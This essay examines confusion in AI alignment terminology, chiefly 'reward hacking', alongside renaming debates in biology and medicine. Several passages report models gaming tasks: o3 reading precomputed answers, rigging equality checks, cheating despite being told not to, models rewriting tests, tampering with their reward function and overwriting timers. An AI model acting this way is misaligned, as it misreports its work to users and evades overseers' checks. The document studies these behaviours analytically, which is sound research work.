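### A word that came to name a community

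A technical word can also come to show which group a researcher belongs to. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, examine the term "mechanistic interpretability". Interpretability research tries to explain how AI models work, and they found four uses of "mechanistic" within it:

- In the narrow technical sense, the research must make a claim about causes.
- In the broad technical sense, it can be any study of a model's internal workings.
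- In the narrow cultural sense, it is the work of a particular movement.
- In the broad cultural sense, it is the whole field of interpretability.

The movement developed alongside an older community of interpretability researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the word's multiple meanings to the division between the two communities.

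In its narrow cultural sense, "mechanistic interpretability" means work done by a particular community, so two people could do the same experiment and only one of them would be doing mechanistic interpretability. A reader who took the term as a description of the method would look for a difference between the experiments that didn't exist. Assuming that two things differ because their names do is called the jangle fallacy, and here it could lead readers to overlook relevant older research.

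Saphra and Wiegreffe's history is good evidence that a word like "mechanistic" can mark membership in a community, but it doesn't show that anyone chose the word to keep others out. Many researchers from the older community have since begun to call their own work mechanistic, so the word is now less useful for telling the communities apart and less informative about anyone's methods.

### Do people use jargon to gain status?

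Brown, Anicich and Galinsky (2020), in *Compensatory Conspicuous Communication*, report nine studies of whether people use jargon to make up for low status. In an analysis of about 64,000 dissertations, authors from lower-status universities used more jargon in their titles. Universities differ in many ways, so the dissertations alone can't show why. But the researchers also ran experiments that assigned people to lower-status or higher-status positions. Those given lower status used more jargon as a result, even in live conversation, because they were more concerned with how the audience would judge them and less with being clear.

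These results don't fit the idea that established insiders use difficult words to keep newcomers out. If the results apply to alignment, newcomers and people at little-known institutions should use its jargon most heavily, but they would mostly be repeating existing terms rather than inventing them. Well-known researchers have a better chance of getting a new term or meaning adopted, as the dispute over "inner alignment" suggests.

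In *Research Debt*, Olah and Carter offer a more charitable explanation for unclear writing. They accept that some researchers want their work to look difficult, but consider the lack of support for distillation a bigger problem. They are judging from experience, and they discuss poor explanation in general, not changes in terminology. But their explanation could account for some behaviour that looks like signalling, such as when an author leaves out a bridging note because she has no time to write one, not because she wants to exclude anybody.

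Some alignment researchers have also chosen their words with outsiders in mind. In 2021, the CoinRun researchers hoped to reach machine-learning researchers outside the alignment community. That counts against the idea that they wanted a private language, although they may still have wanted to impress that audience.

Signalling and honest clarification are hard to tell apart because both can lead insiders to abandon a word once outsiders start to use it. Insiders may drop the word because it has become too common to signal membership, or because outsiders have blurred its meaning. plex's proposal to split "alignment" fits either explanation, although the post gives detailed reasons for thinking that the meaning has blurred.

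Signalling does lead to some predictions that honest clarification does not:

- Insiders will replace a word that outsiders have adopted even if the outsiders use it correctly.
- Writers will use more jargon when they care about impressing their readers, even if those readers would understand plain words equally well.
- Writers with low status will use more jargon than established writers on the same subject.
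- People will use less jargon when nobody can connect the text with them or their reputation.

People who only want to be clear should define a new term, explain how it relates to the old one, and drop it if readers don't find it any clearer.

The studies by Brown and colleagues support the predictions about impressing readers and about low status, but they did not include alignment researchers. Neither Saphra and Wiegreffe's history nor Roytburg and Miller's network tests any of the four predictions. To test the first prediction in alignment, researchers could record when outsiders began to use each of the field's terms and ask experts whether the outsiders used it correctly. If insiders mostly kept the terms that outsiders used correctly and replaced the ones that outsiders had blurred, clarification would be the better explanation.

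## What does it cost to keep a misleading term?

A misleading term can do harm for as long as people use it, though replacing it makes work for readers. "Reward hacking" is the strongest case for new terms in alignment. People apply it to a robot that shuts its eyes to avoid seeing dirt, a chatbot that flatters people because flattery scored well in training, and a coding model that rewrites the tests it was supposed to pass. One researcher says the shared name nearly led him to withdraw a claim because of evidence that had no bearing on it.

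### How "reward hacking" came to mean so much

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists reward hacking as one of five practical problems for AI research. Reward hacking occurs when a clever, easy solution maximises the designer's objective but defeats its purpose. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for not seeing any mess could close its eyes instead of cleaning the office.

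In another of their examples, designers notice that good cleaning uses a lot of bleach and reward the robot for using it, so the robot may pour bleach down the drain. This illustrates Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. An agent that plays a board game could also tamper with the sensor that counts its score, which researchers call wireheading. The term therefore covered both systems that exploit a badly chosen measure and systems that interfere with the measuring device.

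Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition. They compare a proxy reward, which a system optimises, with a true reward, which captures what people want. Let J_proxy(π) and J_true(π) be the average totals that a policy π earns under each. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

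J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Switching from π to π′ improves the proxy score and makes the real result worse. Suppose a householder wants the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen clean, and cares about each equally, but rewards a robot only for cleaning the attic. These rewards are hackable because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the householder would prefer two clean rooms to one. If the householder rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom equally, the rewards are unhackable because a higher score never means fewer clean rooms.

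Few pairs of rewards pass this test. If a system can randomize its actions with any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies the same way or one of them is constant. Nearly every proxy is therefore hackable in principle, but we can infer little from this about whether a particular system has hacked its proxy.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward rise and fall together. A system is reward hacking if it optimises the proxy and earns less true reward than the base policy. Suppose ordinary drivers score 50 on what the designers care about. An AI trained to increase average speed climbs to 70, then falls to 60 while its speed keeps rising. The fall shows that the rewards are hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, but the AI isn't reward hacking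 by the 2024 definition because it still beats the drivers. Laidlaw (2025), one of the researchers behind that definition, admitted in the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* that "you kind of know it when you see it".

Skalse and colleagues' paper has also had two titles. The conference version is called *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, although its abstract still defines "reward hacking". Leike and colleagues had used "reward gaming" in 2018 for cases without tampering. Skalse and colleagues think the line between gaming and tampering is imprecise, and treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. A reader who knew the 2018 sense would wrongly expect the conference paper to exclude tampering.

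Both formal definitions concern a reward that a system optimises. By 2025 people were also using the term for models that cheat on tasks described in a prompt. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports its tests of OpenAI's o3. When METR asked o3 to write a fast program, the model found and returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated. In another task, it changed how the software compared two values so that they always appeared equal.

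METR acknowledges in a footnote that it is using the term loosely, because o3 received no reward for its test scores. METR took the cheating as evidence that o3 had learned to cheat in training, where cheating did earn reward, and kept doing it in the tests.

A caveat in a footnote is easily lost when other people repeat the results. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026), who writes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, reproduces METR's figures under the heading "% reward hacking" without it. Rogero also applies the term to systems that learn from labelled examples and receive no reward. One such system learned to recognise pneumonia in chest scans partly by recognising which hospital a scan came from, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. That failure is more like that of the robot that learned to follow green doors than like one caused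 by a badly chosen reward.

### Azarbal's two terms

Azarbal (2026), in *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a post on LessWrong, proposes to separate two things:

- Misspecified-reward exploitation: during reinforcement learning, a model earns high reward through a strategy that its developers would have preferred not to reward.
- Task gaming: a model takes shortcuts or cheats on a task that somebody has described to it in words.

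In misspecified-reward exploitation, the model earns high training reward but does badly at what its developers intended. Similarly, in task gaming, it does well on something like a set of software tests but badly at what the user intended. People can recognise task gaming from behaviour alone, but identifying misspecified-reward exploitation requires knowing how the model was trained.

Exploiting a misspecified reward and cheating on tasks often occur together, because a training environment with flawed tests will reward a model for gaming them. But a model can also exploit a misspecified reward without cheating on any task, for example by learning to flatter people or overuse the word "genuinely" because training rewarded it. Researchers have also made models game tasks without any flawed reward, by training them on documents about reward hacking. Azarbal also mentions speculation that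 well-designed training may teach models to be persistent, and that they then cheat when they can't succeed honestly.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If a flawed reward caused the cheating, developers can correct the reward or close the loopholes in the training environment. If the habit came from somewhere else, Azarbal suggests trying to change the model's dispositions so that it tries less hard to look successful and admits failure more readily.

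Suppose a model cheats on 10 of every 100 tasks, six times because of flawed training rewards and four times because of excessive persistence. Correcting every reward would still leave four cases of cheating. A developer who took the name "reward hacking" literally might spend months looking for a reward flaw that didn't exist to explain those four.

Closing loopholes in tests can reduce cheating whatever its cause. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) reports that this reduced exploits by 87.7 per cent in Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026). The reduction is large, but it doesn't show that the models became less inclined to cheat, because they had fewer opportunities to do so.

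### Mistakes that the shared name encourages

Giving separate findings the same name can make them look like repeated evidence for one claim. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) groups two studies under "reward hacking" and finds a consistent, weakly positive signal from both. Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models in a series of environments that were increasingly easy to game, and found that the models occasionally went on to rewrite their own reward function. Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models cheated at tasks without any special training. The review warns that the studies measure "related but distinct phenomena", but someone who read only the heading would think both studies support the same claim.

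*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues against the belief that capable systems trained by reinforcement learning will want reward for its own sake. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward without finishing its task over finishing the task without reward. Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever led the robot to do that, such as recognising rubbish and moving towards it. Turner sees no reason why the robot would want to press the button if it later learned about it, because its training never strengthened any thoughts about doing so.

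When models began to reward hack in 2025, people asked Turner whether reward was the optimization target after all. He replied in *2025-era "reward hacking" does not show that reward is the optimization target*. He argues that a model that hard-codes the answers to a set of tests has found an unintended solution to its task, but hasn't shown that it would abandon the task to get the reward. He calls the first behaviour specification gaming and the second reward optimization, and notes that Amodei and colleagues had called both "reward hacking".

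Turner admits that he himself had drafted a post conceding that some of his predictions were wrong before he remembered that the essay wasn't about specification gaming. He blames the word "reward". He thinks the news would not have seemed to count against the essay if everyone had said that models were gaming specifications.

This is good evidence that the name can mislead even an expert, but it comes from an author defending his own work, who has a reason to prefer the explanation that readers misunderstood him. His own near-retraction is more convincing than his account of his readers, because it is embarrassing to admit. But nobody can test what would have happened in 2025 with a different word, and the essay's title may also have contributed. Someone who read only "reward is not the optimization target" could reasonably expect trained models not to look for easy ways to score well.

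### Does the disagreement survive without the word?

In his 2011 paper "Verbal Disputes", the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a test for disputes like this. The two sides stop using the disputed word, as in tabooing, and look for a part of their original disagreement that they can still state without it. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about something other than the word. Otherwise, it was probably verbal.

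Some of Turner's readers thought he was wrong simply because models rewrite tests. That dispute is only about the term "reward hacking", since Turner agrees that models do this and his essay made no claim about it. Other readers believe that models rewrite tests because they want reward, and calling the behaviour "specification gaming" would not settle their disagreement with Turner. One forum critic insists that language models do optimise for reward. Another argues that training could produce an inner learning process that pursues reward, whatever training method the developers use.

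Turner has said he would be proved wrong by a system that, after ordinary reinforcement learning, chose reward over finishing the task more than 70 per cent of the time in a wide range of tasks, and tried to influence the reward signal itself. In the experiment by Denison and colleagues, the model modified its reward function in 8 of about 33,000 trials. Turner counts this as support for his view, while the 2026 review calls it striking that models did this at all without being trained to. These judgements are compatible, because a model can be capable of tampering without reward being its main aim.

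Rogero reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research (2026) tested what o3 did when human instructions conflicted with the preferences of the system grading it, and found that it increasingly favoured the grader as training went on. Favouring the grader is closer to wanting reward than hard-coding a test is, but a model that tries to satisfy a grader might still not abandon its task just to change a number.

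Chalmers's test also separates what METR observed from why it happened. METR and Azarbal agree about what o3 did in the tests. Azarbal doubts this proves that o3 learned to cheat by being rewarded for it in training, because the behaviour could have other causes. That disagreement is factual, and OpenAI could investigate it by examining o3's training. Calling the behaviour "reward hacking" makes it easy to assume that rewards in training caused it.

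### Cases that the new terms don't sort cleanly

One commenter on Turner's post raised the case of a model that was told to make a program run quickly and overwrote the timer to always show zero. This could be reward optimization, because the model tampered with the measurement, or specification gaming, because it produced the low number it was asked for. The commenter suspected that the distinction might not be natural. Another commenter would treat the timer as an input to the reward, like a camera, so that changing it would not count as changing the reward itself, but agreed that there were probably borderline cases.

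Azarbal's terms fit the timer case better. The model gamed its task, and whether it also exploited a misspecified reward depends on how it was trained. The terms are harder to apply to a model that works out how its training is scored and aims for a high score. Earning reward is then a task the model can cheat at, so exploiting a misspecified reward starts to look like task gaming. Azarbal accepts this but says researchers don't seem to have observed such a model yet and shouldn't choose a vocabulary that assumes one.

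Neither pair of terms settles what counts as cheating. In one of METR's programming tasks, the agent often assumed it had access to the answers and wrote code to read them, but there were none. METR counted this as reward hacking but doubted that it was really cheating. In another task, models used forbidden operations, but METR left the task out of its count because the models might have forgotten the rule.

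When METR added "Please do not cheat" to one prompt, o3 still planned to cheat in 80 per cent of 20 runs, the same rate as without the instruction. One forum writer objects to the term "specification gaming" because a model that cheats after such an instruction is violating its specification, not exploiting it. "Task gaming" avoids this objection because Azarbal's definition includes plain cheating.

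Another researcher thinks the name should not depend on training. Suppose a model passes a coding test by deleting the difficult cases. It has exploited a misspecified reward if a company used the score in training, but not if the company only recorded it. The model does the same thing in both cases, and the researcher wants to call both specification gaming without asking how the score was used. This makes sense for counting incidents, but it is less useful for preventing them, which requires knowing the cause.

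Some readers also doubted that Turner's distinction matters. One pointed out that a system that does whatever would earn a high score usually behaves like one that pursues the score itself, and that the two differ only if the system gets a chance to overwrite the score. Another replied that developers who knew they had a true reward optimizer would worry less about inner alignment and more about protecting the reward mechanism.

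### The repair adds more names

The literature already uses "reward hacking", "specification gaming", "reward gaming", "reward tampering", "wireheading" and "cheating", and "misspecified-reward exploitation" and "task gaming" are now added to these. Azarbal suggests keeping "reward hacking" for misspecified-reward exploitation. If other researchers agree, the familiar term will have a narrower meaning, and the title of METR's 2025 post will be wrong under the new definition. If they don't, newcomers will have two more terms to learn.

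Azarbal and Turner also divide the behaviour differently from each other, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides it in a third way. It separates flawed rewards from environments with too few constraints, which let an agent use glitches to bypass the challenge. Each has its own remedy, which is to change the reward or to fix the environment, although the boundary is "necessarily fuzzy". Applying the three sets of definitions to the same four cases gives three different groupings:

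| Behaviour | Turner | Azarbal | *AI Finds A Way* |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training, a boat circles to collect power-ups instead of racing | Specification gaming | Misspecified-reward exploitation | Flawed reward |
| In training, a chatbot learns to flatter because flattery scores well | Specification gaming | Misspecified-reward exploitation | Flawed reward |
| In a test after training, a model rewrites the scoring code | Specification gaming | Task gaming | Too few constraints |
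| In training, an agent overwrites its own reward with the highest possible number | Reward optimization | Misspecified-reward exploitation | Too few constraints |

Each division can be useful. Turner's is about what a system wants, Azarbal's is about where its behaviour came from, and the third is about what engineers should repair. But a reader who took them as three sets of names for one distinction would misclassify at least one case.

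Researchers have shown little sign so far of adopting Azarbal's terms. One commenter on the post offered to try them and said other people already used "cheating". Seven works published between May and October 2026 use neither term where they discuss the behaviour. *Every Model Cheats* calls it cheating and treats it as a kind of specification gaming. *AI Finds A Way* treats "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as synonyms, while Thaman considers specification gaming the general problem and uses "reward hacking" to emphasise exploitation of the reward signal or the evaluation. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) uses "specification gaming" for exploiting a reward. Rogero uses "reward hacking" for almost everything, including cyberattacks by OpenAI's models that seemed to be attempts to cheat on tests.

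The distinction would have helped in the two remaining works. One is the review that used "reward hacking" for two different phenomena and had to explain that they were different. The other is *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, in which Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned some simple safety puzzles into text. Without further training, language models earned high visible scores but did worse on a hidden measure of safety. This may be task gaming, although the models may also have misunderstood the puzzles. When Çağatan and Zhao then trained a model on the visible score, the gap grew, which is misspecified-reward exploitation. They use "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" for both results.

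These seven works are too few and too recent to show that the proposal has failed. None is a system card, a company's description of a new model's abilities and risks, so they also can't show whether AI companies have started using the terms.

### When "slow" means sooner

"Slow takeoff" can mislead because of the everyday meaning of "slow". A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects to transforming the world. People who predict a slow takeoff expect increasingly capable systems to change the economy along the way, rather than one system to leap ahead suddenly. On LessWrong, Raemon complained that "slow" was a terrible term for what might be an even faster takeoff.

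An official who hears "slow takeoff" may wrongly assume that there is plenty of time to prepare. Suppose AI starts to transform the economy in 2028 and reaches some very high level of ability in 2032. This takeoff is slow because it lasts four years, but it ends four years earlier than a fast takeoff in which little changes until 2036, when a single project reaches the same level within a month.

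Two people arguing over whether takeoff will be slow can apply Chalmers's test by asking how long the change will take and when it will be complete. They may agree about one and disagree about the other. "Gradual takeoff" would probably cause less confusion, since it describes how the change happens without implying when. Raemon, an experienced forum writer, thought "slow takeoff" misleading, but that complaint doesn't show how often the term has misled anyone.

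### Suggestive names

Complaints about misleading names in AI are much older than the field of alignment. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott criticised programmers who gave parts of their programs names such as "understand" or "goal". He argued that a programmer who calls the main part of a program "understand" has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate, and may mislead other people as well as himself. McDermott recommended calling it something like "G0034" and then trying to convince people that G0034 carried out some part of understanding.

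In 2024 Turner applied the same warning to alignment. His list of suspect terms includes "agents", "optimization pressure", "reward", "optimization daemon" and "mesa objective". The last comes from the vocabulary that replaced "daemon", which Hubinger and colleagues had dropped partly because of its human connotations. Turner thought the new vocabulary had connotations of its own.

Turner objects to "reward" because it sounds like something pleasant, so people assume that a system will want it. He had already tried replacing it with "cognition-updater" in his 2022 essay, to emphasise that reward changes how a system works. He also mentioned that he had still believed trained agents pursue reward after writing a doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning. He may have picked up this mistake from the textbooks he quotes, which describe agents as maximising reward, and not from the word alone.

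"Cognition-updater" is suggestive too, because it implies that the system thinks. In his later post on reward hacking, Turner mostly went back to writing "reward". A name like "G0034" avoids the problem by suggesting nothing, but readers couldn't guess its meaning and would struggle to remember it.

Turner accepts that people need some suggestive terms to communicate. He asks researchers to replace them, at least in their private thoughts, with longer descriptions of what a system does. This adds no new names to the literature, but it helps only people who already know that the term is misleading.

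## What do other fields show about renaming and loose concepts?

Older fields have also found that some useful words mislead people, and they have had longer to try remedies. Some have recorded who changed a name, how they did it and whether anyone used the new one. None of these fields closely matches alignment, but the differences help explain which remedies alignment could copy.

### Peirce's rules for naming

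In 1903 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce set out rules for naming in "The Ethics of Terminology", part of a syllabus for a series of lectures. He thought researchers could build on each other's work only if most of them used terms in the same way. He would accept a small number of competing systems that everyone had to learn. He didn't think anyone could impose agreement by decree.

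Under Peirce's rules, writers should call an idea by the name its originator gave it, and use that name in its original sense, unless it is clearly unsuitable. A writer whose idea differs even slightly from the established one should coin a new term instead of reusing the old one. She should first check that the new term fits the idea and won't interfere with existing terms or ones that people may need later. Once others have accepted the term, she is more bound by it than they are.

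Alignment researchers broke several of these rules in their use of "inner" and "outer" alignment. Forum writers stretched "inner alignment" to cover systems with no internal search, where Peirce would have wanted a new term. Hubinger did coin one for the looser idea, "objective robustness", but in the same post he redefined "outer alignment", a term he had helped introduce and others already used. The later change from "objective robustness" to "goal misgeneralization" is easier to defend. Langosco and colleagues thought the old name invited confusion with a different problem, which is a reason to consider it unsuitable.

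Peirce also wanted technical terms to look technical, because he thought a reader who doesn't know what a word means is much better off knowing that he doesn't. The survey of biology students supports him, since no one claimed to understand "epitope" but many wrongly thought they understood "adaptation". By this standard "mesa-optimizer" is a better term than "goal misgeneralization". *Against jargon* advises staying close to ordinary descriptions, which favours "goal misgeneralization".

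Peirce followed his own rules when he lost control of "pragmatism". He had used the word for a method of clarifying an idea by asking what practical effects to expect if it were true of something. William James made the word famous and widened its meaning. The encyclopedia entry *Charles Sanders Peirce* notes that by the early 1900s people were applying it to the views of James, John Dewey and others. In 1905 Peirce let them keep it and renamed his own doctrine "pragmaticism", a word he called "ugly enough to be safe from kidnappers". The new word kept its meaning, but few people adopted it. Philosophers still describe Peirce as a founder of pragmatism, and they mostly reserve "pragmaticism" for discussing his later views. Researchers who leave "alignment" to the companies and coin an uglier word could expect a similar result.

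Peirce's rules are harder to follow in alignment because they require writers to know who introduced a term and what it first meant. LessWrong's wiki dates the Arbital entry on daemons to "probably" 2016, and "AI alignment" spread through forums, universities and companies without one agreed definition. The rules also relied on each writer's conscience, so Peirce couldn't make James obey them.

### How loose concepts help

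Coining a term for every slight difference makes most sense when researchers already know which differences matter, and in a young science they often don't. When the Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word "gene" in 1909, he deliberately left open what genes were made of, so geneticists could study inheritance for decades before anyone showed that genes were made of DNA.

The historian Ilana Löwy argued in a 1992 article on immunology, "The Strength of Loose Concepts", that the vagueness of some concepts helped researchers and doctors from different specialities work together. Her example was the immunological "self", roughly whatever the body treats as its own. She drew on a study by the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer of how professional zoologists and amateur collectors built up a museum together. The two groups wanted specimens for different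 reasons, but they could cooperate because they agreed on how to collect and label them.

Such cooperation works because groups can share a loose meaning of a word while each uses a stricter one internally. In a simplified example, a transplant surgeon might count tissue as "self" if the patient's body accepts it, while a geneticist might require matching genes. The surgeon can still send samples to the geneticist and use the results to choose a donor. They have to agree on what to exchange and whether the transplant worked, but neither has to adopt the other's definition.

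A fetus has genes from its father that the mother lacks, but her body normally tolerates it, so it is partly foreign by the geneticist's definition and self by the surgeon's. If someone claims that the immune system attacks whatever isn't self, pregnancy is a counterexample in the geneticist's sense, while in the surgeon's sense the claim is close to true by definition. A loose term begins to hide disagreement when someone takes a finding that holds in one sense and uses it in an argument that needs another.

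In a 2020 article in *Biology & Philosophy*, the philosopher Celso Neto defended imprecise concepts in biology, arguing that different kinds of imprecision help in different ways. An imprecise concept of the gene helps biologists combine explanations, and "evolutionary novelty" helps them bring together research questions from several disciplines. His main example is "lineage", a line of descent that can be of genes, cells or species. Because the concept doesn't specify which, biologists can carry principles and methods from one area to another. For instance, they can use methods for reconstructing the family tree of species to reconstruct the descent of cells in a tumour.

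"Lineage" is imprecise because it is general, and every specific use fits the general idea. "Reward hacking" is imprecise in a less useful way, because it covers kinds of behaviour that have different causes and need different remedies. The imprecision of "alignment" can be useful or harmful. The term can bring people with different aims to one conference, and a result about following instructions may interest all of them. But if someone then cites that result as evidence that a takeover is less likely, the shared term hides a disagreement.

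Löwy and Neto both studied concepts that had already proved useful, without comparing them with similar concepts defined strictly from the start or with vague ones that led nowhere. Their cases therefore show that looseness can help, but not how often it does. Immunologists with different ideas of the self could also watch the same graft succeed or fail, and alignment researchers often lack such a check. For example, those who disagree about whether present methods will prevent a takeover by much more powerful systems have no equivalent result to look at yet.

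### How biologists keep track of names

Biologists let their concepts change but have rules for what happens to the names. The oldest properly published name for a species usually takes priority. Each name is tied to a type, which is normally a preserved specimen. If taxonomists divide the species, the part that includes the type keeps the old name and the other parts need new ones. Committees can make exceptions, such as keeping a familiar name when priority would replace it with a forgotten older one. Databases record synonyms so that readers can find the current name from an old one.

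Alignment has no type specimens, and one would have been useful when "inner alignment" acquired two senses. A type specimen determines which part of a category keeps the name after a split, though not where the category ends. If Hubinger and colleagues had been able to designate a particular trained system as the type of inner misalignment in 2019, later writers could have asked which sense fitted it better. They couldn't, because nobody had yet confirmed that any trained system was a mesa-optimizer.

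### The dispute over fungi

Even with these rules, names can change fast enough to cause trouble. *A conceptual framework for nomenclatural stability and validity of medically important fungi* (de Hoog, Walsh and colleagues, 2023) compared two editions of an atlas of disease-causing fungi. Only 30 per cent of the names accepted in 2020 had the same meaning as in 2000.

Some fungi were renamed because of a reform intended to simplify naming. Many fungi look very different when they reproduce sexually and asexually, and mycologists had given the two forms separate names, often without knowing that they belonged to one species. DNA sequencing let them match the forms, and in 2011 the International Botanical Congress ended the double naming. Sequencing also led taxonomists to rearrange genera and split species. For example, they distinguished 74 closely related kinds within what had been one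 group of *Fusarium*.

Renaming can lead to both the jangle fallacy, where people assume that different names refer to different things, and the jingle fallacy, where they assume that things with the same name are the same. For example, *Mucor elegans*, *Actinomucor elegans* and *Rhizopus elegans* are the same fungus, but *Apophysomyces elegans* is a different one, despite sharing the name *elegans*.

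According to de Hoog and colleagues, doctors readily accept a new name when it marks a difference that matters to them. Few objected when taxonomists moved one dangerous fungus out of *Penicillium*, whose remaining species live on dead material, and renamed it *Talaromyces marneffei*. Doctors resist when taxonomists split a group of similar fungi on genetic evidence alone. De Hoog and colleagues therefore want clinical laboratories to wait until independent research groups have confirmed a change and a standing committee has reviewed it. They would rather give closely related kinds numbers than names, and they want laboratory reports to include the name of the wider group, as in "*Trichophyton interdigitale* (member of *T. mentagrophytes* species complex)". A doctor who knows only the older name can then still find the older literature.

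They also published a table of recommended names for about 250 common fungi, with synonyms, according to *MycoNews 2023*. They couldn't agree on names for some yeasts. DNA evidence had shown that medically important species of *Candida* belong to eight different families, so they couldn't all stay in that genus. The table still lets laboratories report one of these species as either *Candida glabrata* or *Nakaseomyces glabratus*.

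Kidd, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistencies within the proposed framework for stabilizing fungal nomenclature risk further confusion*, object that allowing two names for a fungus will undo years of work towards having one. They say many laboratories in Australasia and Europe have already switched to the new names successfully, and that going back could damage trust in taxonomy. They also argue that the new names matter for treatment, citing research that links the evolutionary relationships among yeasts to the drugs that work against them. Finally, they ask who was consulted before 11 organisations endorsed the proposal, and how far the new committee could overrule taxonomists' validly published names.

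Borman, Abdolrasouli and Johnson (2025), in *Name changes for fungi of medical importance, 2022–2024*, reported that most of the revised names had come into wide use without further discussion. They expect new names for common pathogens to take longer, and laboratories to give both old and new names in the meantime. Their account is more persuasive because Borman had signed the 2023 proposal and Abdolrasouli had signed the letter against it.

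Two laboratories that use different names for a fungus can sequence their samples to find out whether they have the same one. Alignment researchers have no comparable test for whether two papers describe the same failure. They have to compare definitions and judge the cases, and they may still disagree, as the timer example showed. A list of synonyms for alignment terms would therefore need notes on where the meanings differ.

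### From NAFLD to MASLD

Liver specialists renamed one of the world's most common diseases by a vote. Nonalcoholic fatty liver disease (NAFLD) was the name for a build-up of fat in the livers of people who drank little alcohol. The name described the disease by what didn't cause it, and some people thought that "nonalcoholic" and "fatty" stigmatised patients. In 2020 a group of experts proposed "metabolic dysfunction–associated fatty liver disease" (MAFLD), with a new definition that set no limit on alcohol. Critics complained that the new definition mixed diseases with different causes and that the new name kept the word "fatty".

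The American, European and Latin American liver associations then organised a larger process, described in *A multisociety Delphi consensus statement on new fatty liver disease nomenclature* (Rinella, Lazarus and colleagues, 2023). They used a modified Delphi method, in which a panel answers several rounds of questions and the organisers revise the questions between rounds. The panel had 236 members from 56 countries, including patient advocates, and there were four online surveys and two meetings. The organisers decided in advance that 67 per cent agreement would count as consensus.

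Of the panel, 74 per cent thought the old names flawed enough to consider changing them, but support for some of the details was much weaker. "Nonalcoholic" seemed stigmatising to 61 per cent and "fatty" to 66 per cent. Both figures were below the threshold, but the organisers made an exception and dropped "fatty". As the general term for all such diseases, 48 per cent preferred "steatotic liver disease" and 46 per cent "fatty liver disease", although "steatotic" is just a technical word for "fatty". The organisers made another exception for the definition, which only 53 per cent voted to revise, or about 92 of the 174 people who answered the last survey.

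No replacement for NAFLD won more than 30 per cent of first choices. The organisers gave the three leading names to a committee of 21 specialists and patient representatives, 15 of them from outside the steering committee. This committee chose "metabolic dysfunction–associated steatotic liver disease", or MASLD, and the steering committee and the leaders of the three associations approved it.

MASLD has a new definition as well as a new name. The diagnosis now requires fat in the liver and at least one of five risk factors, such as high blood pressure or high blood sugar. People who also drink moderate to heavy amounts (140 to 350 grams of alcohol a week for women) go into a separate category called MetALD.

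The panel expected redefinition to do more damage than renaming. Only 18 per cent thought a new name alone would make clinical trials harder to interpret, but 60 per cent thought a new name and definition together could. These were guesses, and the question didn't specify the new definition.

The old and new definitions agree for most patients. Rinella and colleagues report that 98 per cent of NAFLD patients in a European registry met the criteria for MASLD. According to the *EASL–EASD–EASO Clinical Practice Guidelines*, so did 99.8 per cent of those in a specialist clinic and 94.7 per cent of those in a survey of the general United States population. The guidelines therefore apply earlier evidence on NAFLD to MASLD, but warn that it may not hold for people with MetALD.

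Specialists adopted the new name quickly, partly because some journals required it. Malhi, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Precipitous changes in nomenclature and definitions*, announced that the American association's journals would not accept new studies of human patients that used the old terms, and that they expected all such studies they published to follow the new definitions by mid-2024. *MASLD Management in Spain* found that gastroenterologists there were well aware of the change. *Intelligent Liver Function Testing (iLFT)* reports that a laboratory system for diagnosing liver disease could match its existing categories directly to the new names in 2024, and that its operators sent users a newsletter explaining the new names.

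The new name had spread much less outside the specialism. In September 2024, about 15 months after the change, Lazarus, White and colleagues surveyed people in New York, Los Angeles, Chicago and Houston (*Awareness of metabolic dysfunction–associated steatotic liver disease (MASLD) in 4 major cities*, 2025).

| Group | Had heard of "MASLD" | Had heard of "fatty liver disease" |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 18.7% | 78.1% |
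| People with diabetes | 37.8% | 85.4% |
| Primary care providers | 54.7% | 86.6% |

This gap overstates how much recognition was lost in the renaming, because the survey compared a new abbreviation with an ordinary English phrase more than forty years old. To measure the loss, Lazarus and colleagues would have needed to know how many people had heard of "NAFLD". Still, nearly half of the doctors and other staff who see these patients first did not report having heard of the new name, which specialist papers and letters now use.

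Reviews also differ in how they handle the older literature. *The NLRP3 inflammasome in metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease* keeps the old terms because most existing papers use them. *Mitochondrial Dysfunction in Metabolic-Syndrome-Related MASLD/MASH* uses the new terms and has a section on interpreting studies that predate them, including possible differences in alcohol limits.

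The earlier proposal, MAFLD, also still has support. *Metabolic (dysfunction)-associated fatty liver disease metrics and contributions to liver research*, which favours MAFLD, reports that several national and regional groups still endorse that name or "fatty liver disease". Many languages have no separate words for "fatty" and "steatotic", and most patients in a recent global survey considered "fatty liver disease" a neutral term. *Evaluation of Stigma Toward Fatty Liver Disease* also considers the evidence of stigma largely lacking. The disease still has more than one name, despite the efforts of three associations, a formal vote and the cooperation of major journals.

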